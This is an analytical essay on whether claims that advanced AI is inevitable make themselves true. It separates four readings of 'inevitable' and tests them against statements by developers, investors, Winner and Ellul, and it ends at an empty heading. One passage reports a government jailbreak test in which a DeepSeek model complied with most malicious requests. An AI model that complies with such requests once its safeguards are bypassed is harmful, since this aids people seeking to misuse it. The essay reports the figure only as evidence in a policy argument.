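# Claims that advanced AI is inevitable, and whether they make themselves true

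## What "inevitable" can mean when it is said of AI

To call advanced AI inevitable is to claim that someone will build it no matter what any one actor decides, or what all actors decide together. Heads of AI companies make this claim, often while explaining why they keep building a technology whose risks worry them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, made it in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", that if one company holds back, others will get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He considered it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially.

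A statement like this may simply describe the situation developers are in. Rivalry between companies and between states, and the money at stake, may leave them no real choice, whether or not anyone talks about inevitability. But the claim may also help cause what it predicts. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that belief in a coming AI transformation creates competitive pressure to get there first. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a narrative that technology leaders push. Amodei allows that beliefs can work this way when, early in the same essay, he calls the belief that AI doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling" one.

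In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner uses "technological imperative" to mean that once people have chosen a technology, they must rebuild its surroundings so that it can work. His account helps separate pressures that exist before anyone chooses to build a technology from requirements that arise afterwards.

### What it takes to build frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model predicts text and other data well. Pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, takes the most time and money, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Later stages teach the model to follow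 instructions and to work through problems step by step.

Training needs specialised chips in very large numbers, electricity to run them, data, people who know how to do it, and capital to pay for all of this. Few people have the necessary skills. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, an essay against the claim, describes a group so small that its members keep moving between the same companies. He says that pushing the frontier slightly forward costs hundreds of billions of dollars. He gives no source, but developers do raise money on a comparable scale. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

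Somebody could restrict each of these inputs to slow AI down. Amodei's essay describes the recipe for powerful AI as so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation. But he also wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which he expects to hold them back for a few years. Governments can therefore slow AI development by limiting access to computation. A finished model is harder to contain because its weights are files, and anyone who steals a copy avoids the cost of training. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make such theft more difficult.

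People who call AI inevitable also differ over which kind of AI they mean. Fisher and Severini loosely define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, describes superintelligence as AI with an intellect beyond human capability. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and defines it more precisely as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, has every tool available to a person working at a computer, can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. "Capable AI" is a loose term for all of these.

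Whether advanced AI seems inevitable can depend on whether the term means AGI or superintelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they treat superintelligence as something to choose deliberately, with limits on how far it may surpass people. Someone could consistently believe that AGI is inevitable and that superintelligence is not.

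### Four readings

"Capable AI is inevitable" can mean any of these:

1. Somebody will build it at some time (eventual arrival).
2. Somebody will build it at about the same time, whoever abstains (unchanged timing).
3. No single actor can prevent it (no lone veto).
4. All actors together cannot prevent it (no joint veto).

A small example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that three companies could build a certain system. Company A would need 24 months, B would need 26 and C would need 60. The system arrives when the fastest company still working on it finishes, so if all three work on it, it arrives in month 24. If only A drops out, it arrives two months later. If only B or only C drops out, the date doesn't change. If A and B both drop out, it arrives in month 60. The three companies can prevent the system if they all stop and keep their word, but no company can prevent it alone.

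If B is removed from the story, A's decision to abstain delays advanced AI by three years but still doesn't prevent it, because C eventually builds it. A developer that cannot prevent advanced AI can therefore still have a great deal of influence over when it arrives.

In symbols, let t_i be the time that actor i needs and S the set of actors who abstain. The arrival time is then

T(S) = the smallest t_i among actors i outside S.

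"Unchanged timing" means that T(S) stays close to its original value when S contains any one actor. "No lone veto" is a much weaker condition, since it requires only that T(S) stay finite in that case. The formula treats each company's pace as fixed, but real companies affect one another's pace. Followers copy the leader's published methods and hire its staff, so if the leader abstained, they might slow down too, or they might gain its customers and engineers and speed up.

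If S contains everybody, nobody is left to finish building capable AI, so the claim that all actors together cannot prevent it is false when taken literally. Borretti makes the same point by contrasting the orbits of the planets, which are inevitable, with human action, which is not. Amodei thinks AI may be only a year or two from building its own successors without human help. That would leave people less time to decide whether to prevent it, but they could still decide before then.

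People who deny a joint veto presumably mean that, in practice, the actors will never all stop at once, because some will refuse an agreement and others will sign it and cheat. Amodei argues this way. He points to the economic and military value of AI and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt, and says he cannot see how anyone would convince authoritarian states to stop. This is a judgement about diplomacy and verification, so evidence about treaties, inspections and chip supply could strengthen or weaken it, while the history of the transistor has very little bearing on it.

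Eventual arrival is the easiest of the four meanings to believe and the least informative, but it is still not certain. Fisher and Severini separate a "strong" camp, which holds that AI will inevitably transform society, from a "weak" camp, which holds only that it probably will. For the weak camp they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named two conditions for such a future. Current technological trends must continue and superintelligence must be feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed. Some philosophers of mind, including John Searle, have argued that non-biological intelligence is impossible. If they are right, advanced AI will never arrive.

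Even if both of Bostrom's conditions hold, they don't settle when advanced AI will arrive. Borretti objects that the word "inevitable" on its own covers the whole future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen. He suggests "n-inevitable" instead, for something bound to happen within n years. The claim that advanced AI is 10-inevitable, for example, would be false if it hadn't arrived after ten years.

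A claim that advanced AI is inevitable can also leave open how it will arrive. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable while conceding that nobody could yet predict the process that would produce it. Such a claim can leave open who will control the technology, too. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not regard a good outcome as guaranteed. The alternatives he names, as quoted in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, are control of superintelligence by a handful of companies and power spread among people at large.

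Claims about AI's design can be ambiguous in a similar way. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was very close. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a post from the next day in which he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". The two statements are consistent if "this path" means society handing itself over to AI. Giella reports that Wang objected to such a handover and called the industry's talk of inevitability a form of "lazy thinking".

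### Which argument needs which reading

A developer can best justify joining the race by showing that its abstention would not change when the system arrives. Under this replaceability argument, abstaining changes little because a near-identical system would appear in nearly the same month anyway. A developer who can show only that no single developer could veto the system has more to prove. Its abstention might still delay the system by years, so it must show that what it can achieve by taking part, such as a safer design or a voice in regulation, is worth more than that delay. Eventual arrival alone does not justify joining in either case. Borretti compares arguing from it to reasoning that, since one is going to die someday, one might as well die today.

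An argument against coordinated restraint, in which several developers or countries slow or stop together by agreement or by law, has to deny the joint veto, meaning their power to stop AI by acting together. Showing that each company is powerless alone does not support that argument, and can even be a reason to act together. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI called for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its proposal makes sense only if one developer cannot restrain the others by pausing alone, but developers can restrain AI together. Constantin also notes that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company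 that broke the rules, and people who doubt that a joint halt would last will raise these omissions.

In a second essay of November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, quotes and disputes this claim in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless. This plan would test whether a joint halt is feasible by trying to negotiate one. Amodei's phrase also combines two claims that need separate evidence. If a pause is feasible but undesirable, then the arrival of AI on the present schedule is a choice, which its defenders have to justify by its results.

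Speakers often give evidence for one reading of "inevitable" and then draw a conclusion that depends on another. The passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* touches all four readings within a few sentences. Amodei mentions the transistor and the control of fire, which are at most evidence that advanced AI will arrive eventually. The transistor dates from 1947, so whatever it made inevitable has taken more than 75 years to come within reach, and another ten years would still be consistent with the argument. Yet he concludes that substantial slowing is untenable, which is a claim about pace.

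Amodei's remark that other companies would be nearly as fast is also about pace. If true, it is evidence that the timing would not change, but only for the case where one company abstains. He says that authoritarian states would keep going, which is a weaker claim than that they would arrive as soon. His own plan depends on their arriving later, because it uses chip controls to give democracies a buffer of a few years in which to build more carefully. Amodei calls this a "slight moderation", but a few years is long compared with the one or two years in which he thinks powerful AI could arrive.

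Borretti questions how something inevitable could be so centralised. He counts in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, with the same people and methods, and only two countries in the race, America and China. His count of companies is debatable, since Google and Meta are also training advanced models, but even with five or six companies, an agreement to stop would need few signatures. That weakens the case against a joint veto. It does not show that capable AI will fail to arrive within ten years, because people who could stop something may well not do so. The same facts also slightly support the replaceability argument. Two companies that share staff, ideas and methods are close substitutes, so if one stopped, the other might be only months behind.

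## The argument as developers and investors state it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the field's top fifty or so people. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the staff would receive startup-like pay. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from public records, as does *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk replied that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails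 from 2016*. OpenAI followed about six months later.

Altman wanted the new project to be first, so it had to beat Google. Unless it slowed Google down, for instance by hiring its researchers, it could do that only by finishing before Google would have, which would bring AI forward. The plan therefore makes little sense if "going to happen anyway" means that the date was fixed. Altman denied the joint veto but assumed that a well-staffed newcomer could change who built AI and when.

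He gave no reason for thinking AI unstoppable. Developers and investors have since given several, which fall roughly into three groups. Some argue from historical necessity, saying that AI is latent in existing technology. Others argue from rivalry, saying that a worse actor will build it first if they don't. Others make the safer hands argument, which is that AI is coming anyway, so a careful developer had better lead. Many speakers combine these arguments.

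### Historical necessity

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all jobs, make the boldest case. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain who chooses a course. People can delay the stream with barriers, but it still reaches the valley floor. On this view, physical constraints and economic incentives roughly determine which technologies people develop, in what order and in what way.

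They argue that every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, so nobody is free to invent things in any order. Once the prerequisites exist, invention tends to follow quickly, often by several people independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining. As an example from AI, they estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became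 available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

They also point to societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so different societies arrive at the same solution.

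This evidence supports some readings of "inevitable" much better than others. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that little changes if one inventor holds back. If Bell had never filed, the world would still have had Gray's telephone. But nobody in these examples was trying to stop the telephone or the jet engine, so they are almost no evidence of whether everyone together could have done so. They also involve inventions that a person or a small team could afford to pursue, whereas very few companies can pay to train a frontier model. The two-year lag in the case of GPT-4 shows how quickly one company moved once it could, but not how long the world would have waited for the next one. Societies may also converge on the same technologies centuries apart. The Aztecs had no steel or guns when they met an enemy that had both.

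Barnett and his co-founders accept that societies have rejected some technologies, and they try to identify which kinds can be rejected. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do a similar job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons have no such substitute and many countries built them. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but they say its advantages would take decades or centuries to appear, so one generation of restraint proves little. They predict that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they expect this with AI because a machine can in principle perform any task.

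By the same reasoning, they dismiss the hope that companies will build AI only to assist workers. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be present and can clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect competition to favour full automation in nearly every job because only full automation scales in this way. This part of the argument concerns what firms would buy if such robots existed and were cheap enough, not how soon that will be.

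Barnett and colleagues concede in their essay that people may manage to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, but say that people seem unable to forgo it altogether. Their claim is therefore that the technology will arrive eventually. They also say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it, and they close by advertising for software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". The advertisement makes sense only if a few more engineers can affect the date. If the technology will arrive anyway, engineers need another reason to apply, so the founders also argue that sooner is better because the technology would bring medical cures, longer lives and material abundance. That argument has to be judged on its merits whether or not the technology is inevitable.

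Amodei also appeals to historical necessity when he traces powerful AI back to the transistor. He ends *The Adolescence of Technology* by imagining the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species industrialises, faces nuclear weapons and then learns to shape sand into machines that think. But most of his explanation for why nobody can stop AI is economic. He expects it to be worth trillions of dollars a year and complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even the simple measures he favours. He calls AI a "glittering prize" and describes the situation as a trap.

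Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei is far more suspicious of such reasoning. Some people argue that AI systems will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who don't build AI underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. His own case against stopping AI is also an argument from high-level incentives. He has a much longer record to draw on, because states and companies have been competing for centuries and AI systems are new, but that record has to be examined before anyone can call the outcome inevitable.

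### Rivalry

A developer who argues from rivalry has to establish only that a particular rival will keep developing AI, is close behind, and is worse, which doesn't require a theory of history.

The rival has changed. In 2015 and 2016 it was Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Tom's Hardware quotes Musk's worry that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". By 2024 investors were using the language of wartime. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports a quarrel between the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen over whether companies should publish their AI models openly. The headline includes the question "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Anyone who asks that assumes the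 project will go ahead and is asking only who should get the results.

By 2026 the rival was usually China. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, argues that democracies, rather than the Chinese Communist Party, must lead in AI. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and democracies set the rules. In the other, it has done neither, Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead, and authoritarian governments use the best models to automate repression.

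Anthropic gives two sorts of reason for thinking that Chinese control would be worse. The first is deliberate misuse by the Chinese government, which already uses AI for censorship and surveillance and could use powerful AI to carry out repression without depending on human officials. The second is carelessness about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it. These figures are evidence that Chinese companies release models with weaker safeguards, but they don't show how the same companies would behave if they were in the lead or if their government had signed an agreement.

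The paper's facts about computing power count against the idea that China would reach advanced AI just as soon. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories lack the domestic chips and capital to compete, and have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If this is right, an American halt would also slow the Chinese laboratories, which would have no newer American models to learn from. Anthropic doesn't draw that conclusion, and laboratories with enough talent might advance on their own. The company also has a commercial interest, because the controls it recommends would hold back its competitors.

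A leading developer can pause and still finish first if the pause is shorter than its lead and its rivals do not speed up in the meantime. For example, if an American developer could finish a system in month 24 and its nearest Chinese rival in month 36, the American developer could pause for almost a year. Anthropic puts the present American lead at several months or more, though it acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain, and thinks better controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Rivalry would then rule out a long pause by one side but allow a short one.

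Anthropic also accepts that a close race is bad for safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks and governments might hesitate to regulate them. So it wants America to have a larger lead, and it believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. In September 2026, Donald Trump repeated that a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

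The rivalry variant assumes that no single country or company can stop advanced AI alone (the "no lone veto" reading), and that the rival is close enough to benefit from the pause under discussion. It doesn't assume that countries acting together would be unable to stop it, because a country that fears its rival has as much reason to seek a treaty as to race. Anyone who uses the rivalry to justify racing must also claim that no treaty would hold.

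### Safer hands

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, gives the company's best-known reason for building the technology it warns about. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that ground to others.

The sentence applies only if powerful AI is coming regardless, but it doesn't assert that this is so. Amodei did assert it in his essay, which appeared in the same month. Someone who rejects his account of history and geopolitics can accept the sentence and still think that Anthropic should not be building powerful AI.

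The constitution cites Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for support, but *Core views* gives a different main reason. It says that Anthropic exists largely because safety research has to use frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, demonstrating this will probably require large models too. Researchers also need a model of their own to study its inner workings or retrain it, which they can't do through another company's public interface.

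This argument is about knowledge, and inevitability is only a background assumption. Studying the dangers of systems close to human level would be less urgent if nobody were going to build them. Anthropic presents the assumption as a forecast. It says it might prefer a transition spread over centuries but has to prepare for the outcomes it expects. It calls continued progress probable and allows that progress might slow or halt. This wording is much more cautious than Amodei's three years later.

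In 2023 Anthropic also acted as if one company's restraint could matter. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research rather than releasing it. It generally did not publish work that made models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. Neither decision would have had much point if abstaining never affected timing. But Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Other developers had made progress while it waited, as the replaceability argument would lead one to expect.

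*Core views* even describes conditions for stopping. If safety proved essentially unsolvable, Anthropic wrote, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and its job would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent others from doing so. In a slightly less pessimistic case, it mentions halting progress while researchers work on safety. The company was therefore assuming that a joint halt was possible if the evidence was bad enough. In 2026 Amodei still leaves some room for this. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be warranted, once there is better evidence of imminent and specific danger. But if the obstacle is that authoritarian states cannot be made to comply, stronger evidence would seem to help only if it could persuade those states too.

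The "safer hands" argument is strongest under the "unchanged timing" reading, because a careful developer then gives up very little by taking part. Even so, the simple version leaves out a drawback, which is that a company that earns its influence by selling ever better models puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Anthropic says in its constitution that commercial success is central to its mission, since revenue pays for frontier research and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

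The safer hands variant also fits badly with historical necessity. Barnett and his co-founders hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses. If that were true of the features that make AI safe or dangerous, a careful developer could not make AI any safer. Anyone who holds both views has to maintain that AI will arrive whatever people choose, but that its safety depends on who builds it.

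### Speed without inevitability

Some prominent arguments for building quickly don't use the inevitability claim. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, on 15 September 2026, shortly after several AI executives had called for a slower pace. TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026) reports that he told companies to "run as fast as you can", but also said that a company that feels out of control, or thinks its product won't be safe, should pause and get it right. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and described safety as an engineering problem.

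Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggests that developers hold products back until they know they are safe, according to Slashdot. This assumes that a company can pause whenever it needs to, which is nearly the opposite of saying that competition leaves it no choice. Huang also thinks companies can manage this without the state, a view that *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts with Amodei's. He told CBS News that the United States should move as quickly as possible without releasing unsafe products, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* (Free Press Journal). In the days after Dreamforce, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reported that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

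Huang does not need the inevitability claim. "Someone else will build it" answers the charge that a developer is building something dangerous, and he largely rejects that charge. The closest he came to a rivalry argument at Dreamforce was warning businesses not to get left behind. That warning was about using AI, which is a different decision from whether to train a more powerful model, though Nvidia sells the chips for both.

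Andreessen, too, argues mainly from benefits. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he claims that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he likens those deaths to murder. This moral argument against delay presupposes that people can delay AI, since otherwise nobody would be to blame.

### The argument in numbered premises

The following argument for building combines the rivalry and safer hands variants. Claims marked "strategic" are about what actors will do, given what they expect from one another.

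1. Developers can build capable AI (empirical).
2. If one developer abstains, someone else will build it (strategic).
3. One developer's abstention would not delay it by much (empirical).
4. Abstaining would shift control to worse hands (partly empirical, partly moral).
5. Attempts to agree on joint restraint will fail (strategic).
6. A developer should choose whichever available course leads to the better outcome (moral).
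7. Therefore a careful developer should build.

Developers seldom state the sixth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without something like it, because the first five describe a situation without establishing what anyone should do. Some people reject the sixth premise because they think there are things one should not do even if someone else will otherwise do them, so they can accept everything Amodei says about China and still refuse to build advanced AI.

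The premise about worse hands combines a prediction with a ranking. Testers can measure how Chinese laboratories handle malicious requests, but whether a careless democracy is worse than a careful autocracy, or a company worse than a government, depends partly on values. The ranking also requires speakers to judge their own character. Altman's plan in 2015 was to keep Google from being first, and Musk feared a dictatorship under Hassabis. Each developer in a race can sincerely believe that the others are worse, which gives all of them a reason to build, though at most one of them can be right.

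The premises about delay and control are in tension. Abstention causes little delay only if other developers are close substitutes for the one that abstains, but it shifts control to worse hands only if they are poor substitutes. Both premises can hold if the other developers are as fast but less cautious, and a defender of the argument has to show both. The developers that best meet one condition may not meet the other. In Anthropic's account, Chinese laboratories are the clearest example of worse hands, but they have a small fraction of the chips and are therefore the least likely to develop advanced AI by the same date. Other American companies are the most likely to match Anthropic's date, but it is harder to show that they are less cautious.

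The premise about coordination is also narrower than it seems. Amodei calls coordination with authoritarian states hopeless, but he expects a common legal framework to manage the race between companies within democracies, through industry standards and regulation. His version of the argument may therefore show that America should not halt for long on its own, but it cannot show that American companies must race one another.

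People who make this argument also assume, though they rarely say so, that other developers would move at the same pace whether or not the careful developer builds. But a new competitor at the frontier may make the others hurry. Anthropic recognized this danger in 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which research motivated by safety speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. If the careful developer's presence does speed up the others, building does harm that the premises above leave out.

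The premises also differ in how far people can change them. Beliefs don't affect whether computers can support a certain kind of AI, but whether others will build it and whether an agreement would hold depend partly on what developers and governments expect of each other. Public statements help shape those expectations.

### What the texts can show

Studies of the inevitability claim mostly examine what the people making it have written. Fisher and Severini sort predictions of transformative AI by how much certainty each one expresses, and O'Sullivan reads technology leaders' statements as a political narrative. Such studies can show what people claimed, how strongly, and which premises they left out. They can also show changes, such as the shift from Anthropic's "probably" in 2023 to Amodei's "fundamentally untenable" in 2026. But the findings depend heavily on which texts are chosen. A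 reader who collects only essays about inevitability will find the claim everywhere and may miss Huang, who argues for speed without claiming inevitability.

The speakers' motives are harder to judge. Nearly all of these statements had a practical purpose. Altman was pitching a project to a wealthy acquaintance, Barnett and his co-founders were recruiting engineers, and Anthropic's *2028* asks American policymakers for measures that would help Anthropic. But a person can benefit from a claim and also believe it. Altman wrote his email privately, before OpenAI had a product or a public image to protect, which counts against the theory that executives invented the claim later as an excuse, though the email was still a sales pitch. Critics have also read commercial motives into the opposite message. When AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the investor Michael Burry dismissed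 them as self-serving and described warnings of danger as hype ahead of stock market listings, as Slashdot reports. If "we must build" and "we must slow down" can both pass for advertising, readers can't tell from the wording alone which speakers are sincere. Conduct is better evidence, especially when it goes against the speaker's interests, as keeping Claude unreleased in 2022 presumably did.

Texts are even weaker evidence of the belief's effects. Altman told Musk that AI was unstoppable, and within about six months the two had helped to found a company to build it. The belief may have helped to produce the company, but the order of events fits equally well with Musk backing a competitor anyway because he feared DeepMind. To tell these explanations apart, a historian would need to know what the founders and their backers would have done if they had thought AI could be stopped, and the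 emails record only what they believed.

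## Winner's account of the technological imperative

In the 1940s, scientists working on nuclear fission and automatic control were already saying that someone else would have done the work anyway. Winner (1977) collected some of their remarks in *Autonomous Technology* while puzzling over why writers on industrialisation tend to describe the same events in two conflicting ways. They describe a worldwide process that carries everybody along, but also inventors, investors and governments deciding what to build. Amodei's essay also mixes the two when it traces powerful AI back to the transistor and then tells democracies which chips to withhold.

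Winner distinguishes the technological imperative from self-augmentation, two ideas that people usually conflate when they claim that advanced AI is inevitable. The technological imperative applies only once people have chosen a technology. Self-augmentation, a term he takes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, means that new techniques keep arriving regardless of who the individual inventors are.

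### Self-augmentation

Ellul's subject was *la technique*, roughly all the efficient methods a society uses, from machines to office procedures. He thought individual genius had stopped mattering much to its growth. In his view, small results accumulate until a problem is ready to be solved, and then anyone with up-to-date training who works on it will find the answer. A result in one field also makes new techniques possible in others, as the internal combustion engine did with the car and the submarine, so Ellul expected techniques to multiply geometrically.

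Winner reduces the technological imperative to three conditions. People everywhere must be willing to look for innovations and use them, every technical field must have organised researchers, and there must be a stock of existing techniques to recombine. He says that when all three hold, technology is sure to expand rapidly, and each invention has a time when its arrival becomes "virtually (though not absolutely) inevitable".

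Two of the three conditions are about people. Nobody can uninvent the transistor, but people can lose interest in a technology, and funders can close laboratories. The founders of Mechanize argue mostly from the stock of techniques when they say that inventions soon follow their prerequisites. In Winner's account, this happens only where people want inventions and have organised themselves to look for them. His ancient example is Hero of Alexandria, who built a primitive steam engine and a cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, and people used the cart only to wheel gods onto the stage in plays.

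Ellul also limited his law by claiming endless growth only for techniques taken as a whole. He accepted that any single technique may run into barriers. Someone could therefore agree with him about technology in general and still doubt that a particular machine, such as an advanced AI, will ever exist. Winner's remark that each invention has its time goes further. It rests largely on simultaneous invention, the same evidence that the founders of Mechanize use.

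Winner has doubts about Ellul's method. Ellul followed the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that a society is more than the sum of its members and that social facts have social causes. But a theory that leaves out individual decisions from the start can't show that they don't matter. Winner makes this objection to writers who think machines are evolving past humanity, and he asks whether it applies to Ellul too. As a check, he suggests that if self-augmentation is real, some of the people caught up in it should have noticed.

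Winner takes an example from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was in Allied captivity with other German scientists when they learned of the bombing of Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered that uranium atoms can split (fission), withdrew to his room so shaken that the others feared he might harm himself. Reconstructing the conversation from memory years later, Heisenberg recalled saying that the individual scientist is replaceable. He argued that if Einstein had not discovered relativity, Poincaré or Lorentz would have done so sooner or later, and that if Hahn had not discovered fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so "a few years later".

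A delay of a few years would have mattered a great deal. Hahn and Fritz Strassmann made the discovery at the end of 1938, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima less than seven years later. If Fermi or Joliot had made the discovery three years after that, the war might well have ended before anyone had a bomb. So Heisenberg's guess supports the claim that the technology would have arrived eventually, but not that it would have arrived when it did. He was also not a neutral witness, since he had worked on Germany's wartime uranium research and might have found it comforting to think that nobody in particular was responsible.

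The mathematician Norbert Wiener was much gloomier. In 1947 he wrote that the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, could not choose to suppress it. If they tried, they would only hand the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Anthropic used the same safer hands argument in Claude's constitution nearly eighty years later. Wiener said little about timing. Even if the scrupulous engineers had slowed cybernetics down by leaving, they would still have left it to the others. He also had little faith that staying would help. Some people hoped that the good the field did by improving our understanding of society would outweigh the harm it did by concentrating power, but he called that "a very slight hope".

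This testimony is weaker evidence for self-augmentation than Winner seems to think. Scientists caught in a process they couldn't stop might well talk like this, but so might scientists who had picked up a common belief in their profession, or who wanted to feel less guilty. Winner acknowledges another weakness in a note, where he says he had found little sign of scientists suppressing work on moral grounds, but that such evidence might never come to light, and that some scientists had told him they had dropped lines of research for fear of military uses. Histories of technology record the inventions people made, so they make invention look more certain than it was.

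In 1974 and 1975 an international group of molecular biologists stopped part of their research on DNA because it might endanger human life. Winner calls this the first such moratorium in memory and says that, predictably, it did not last. The scientists decided that existing safeguards were adequate. He remarks that the argument that others will do the work anyway "cuts in more than one direction". He doesn't explain this, but the discussions he describes suggest what he meant. Speakers at the meetings warned that high-school students and researchers with no interest in ethics might soon be able to do the dangerous experiments. If the speakers were right, a careful scientist who stops prevents little. But the danger is also greater than it first appeared, which is a reason for rules that bind careless researchers too.

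J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, described a different kind of pressure. He told a security hearing in 1954 that his view of developing the hydrogen bomb had changed once he saw how to do it. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" and said one could argue that the United States shouldn't want such a weapon even if it could have one. By 1951, he said, the design was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue about that. He set aside the question of using the bomb. In the passage Winner quotes, he doesn't mention a rival. The attraction of a good solution was enough to change his view, which is an example of the first of the three conditions.

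Winner concludes that self-augmentation is the work of thousands of researchers, backed by beliefs that their societies cherish. He finds nothing mysterious in it, and he says it doesn't make any outcome inevitable "in any absolute sense". He cites the art historian George Kubler, who observed that the conditions for an event don't guarantee that it will happen when a person can contemplate an action without committing it. Winner's later essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes the idea that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic as naive determinism.

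### What a chosen technology requires

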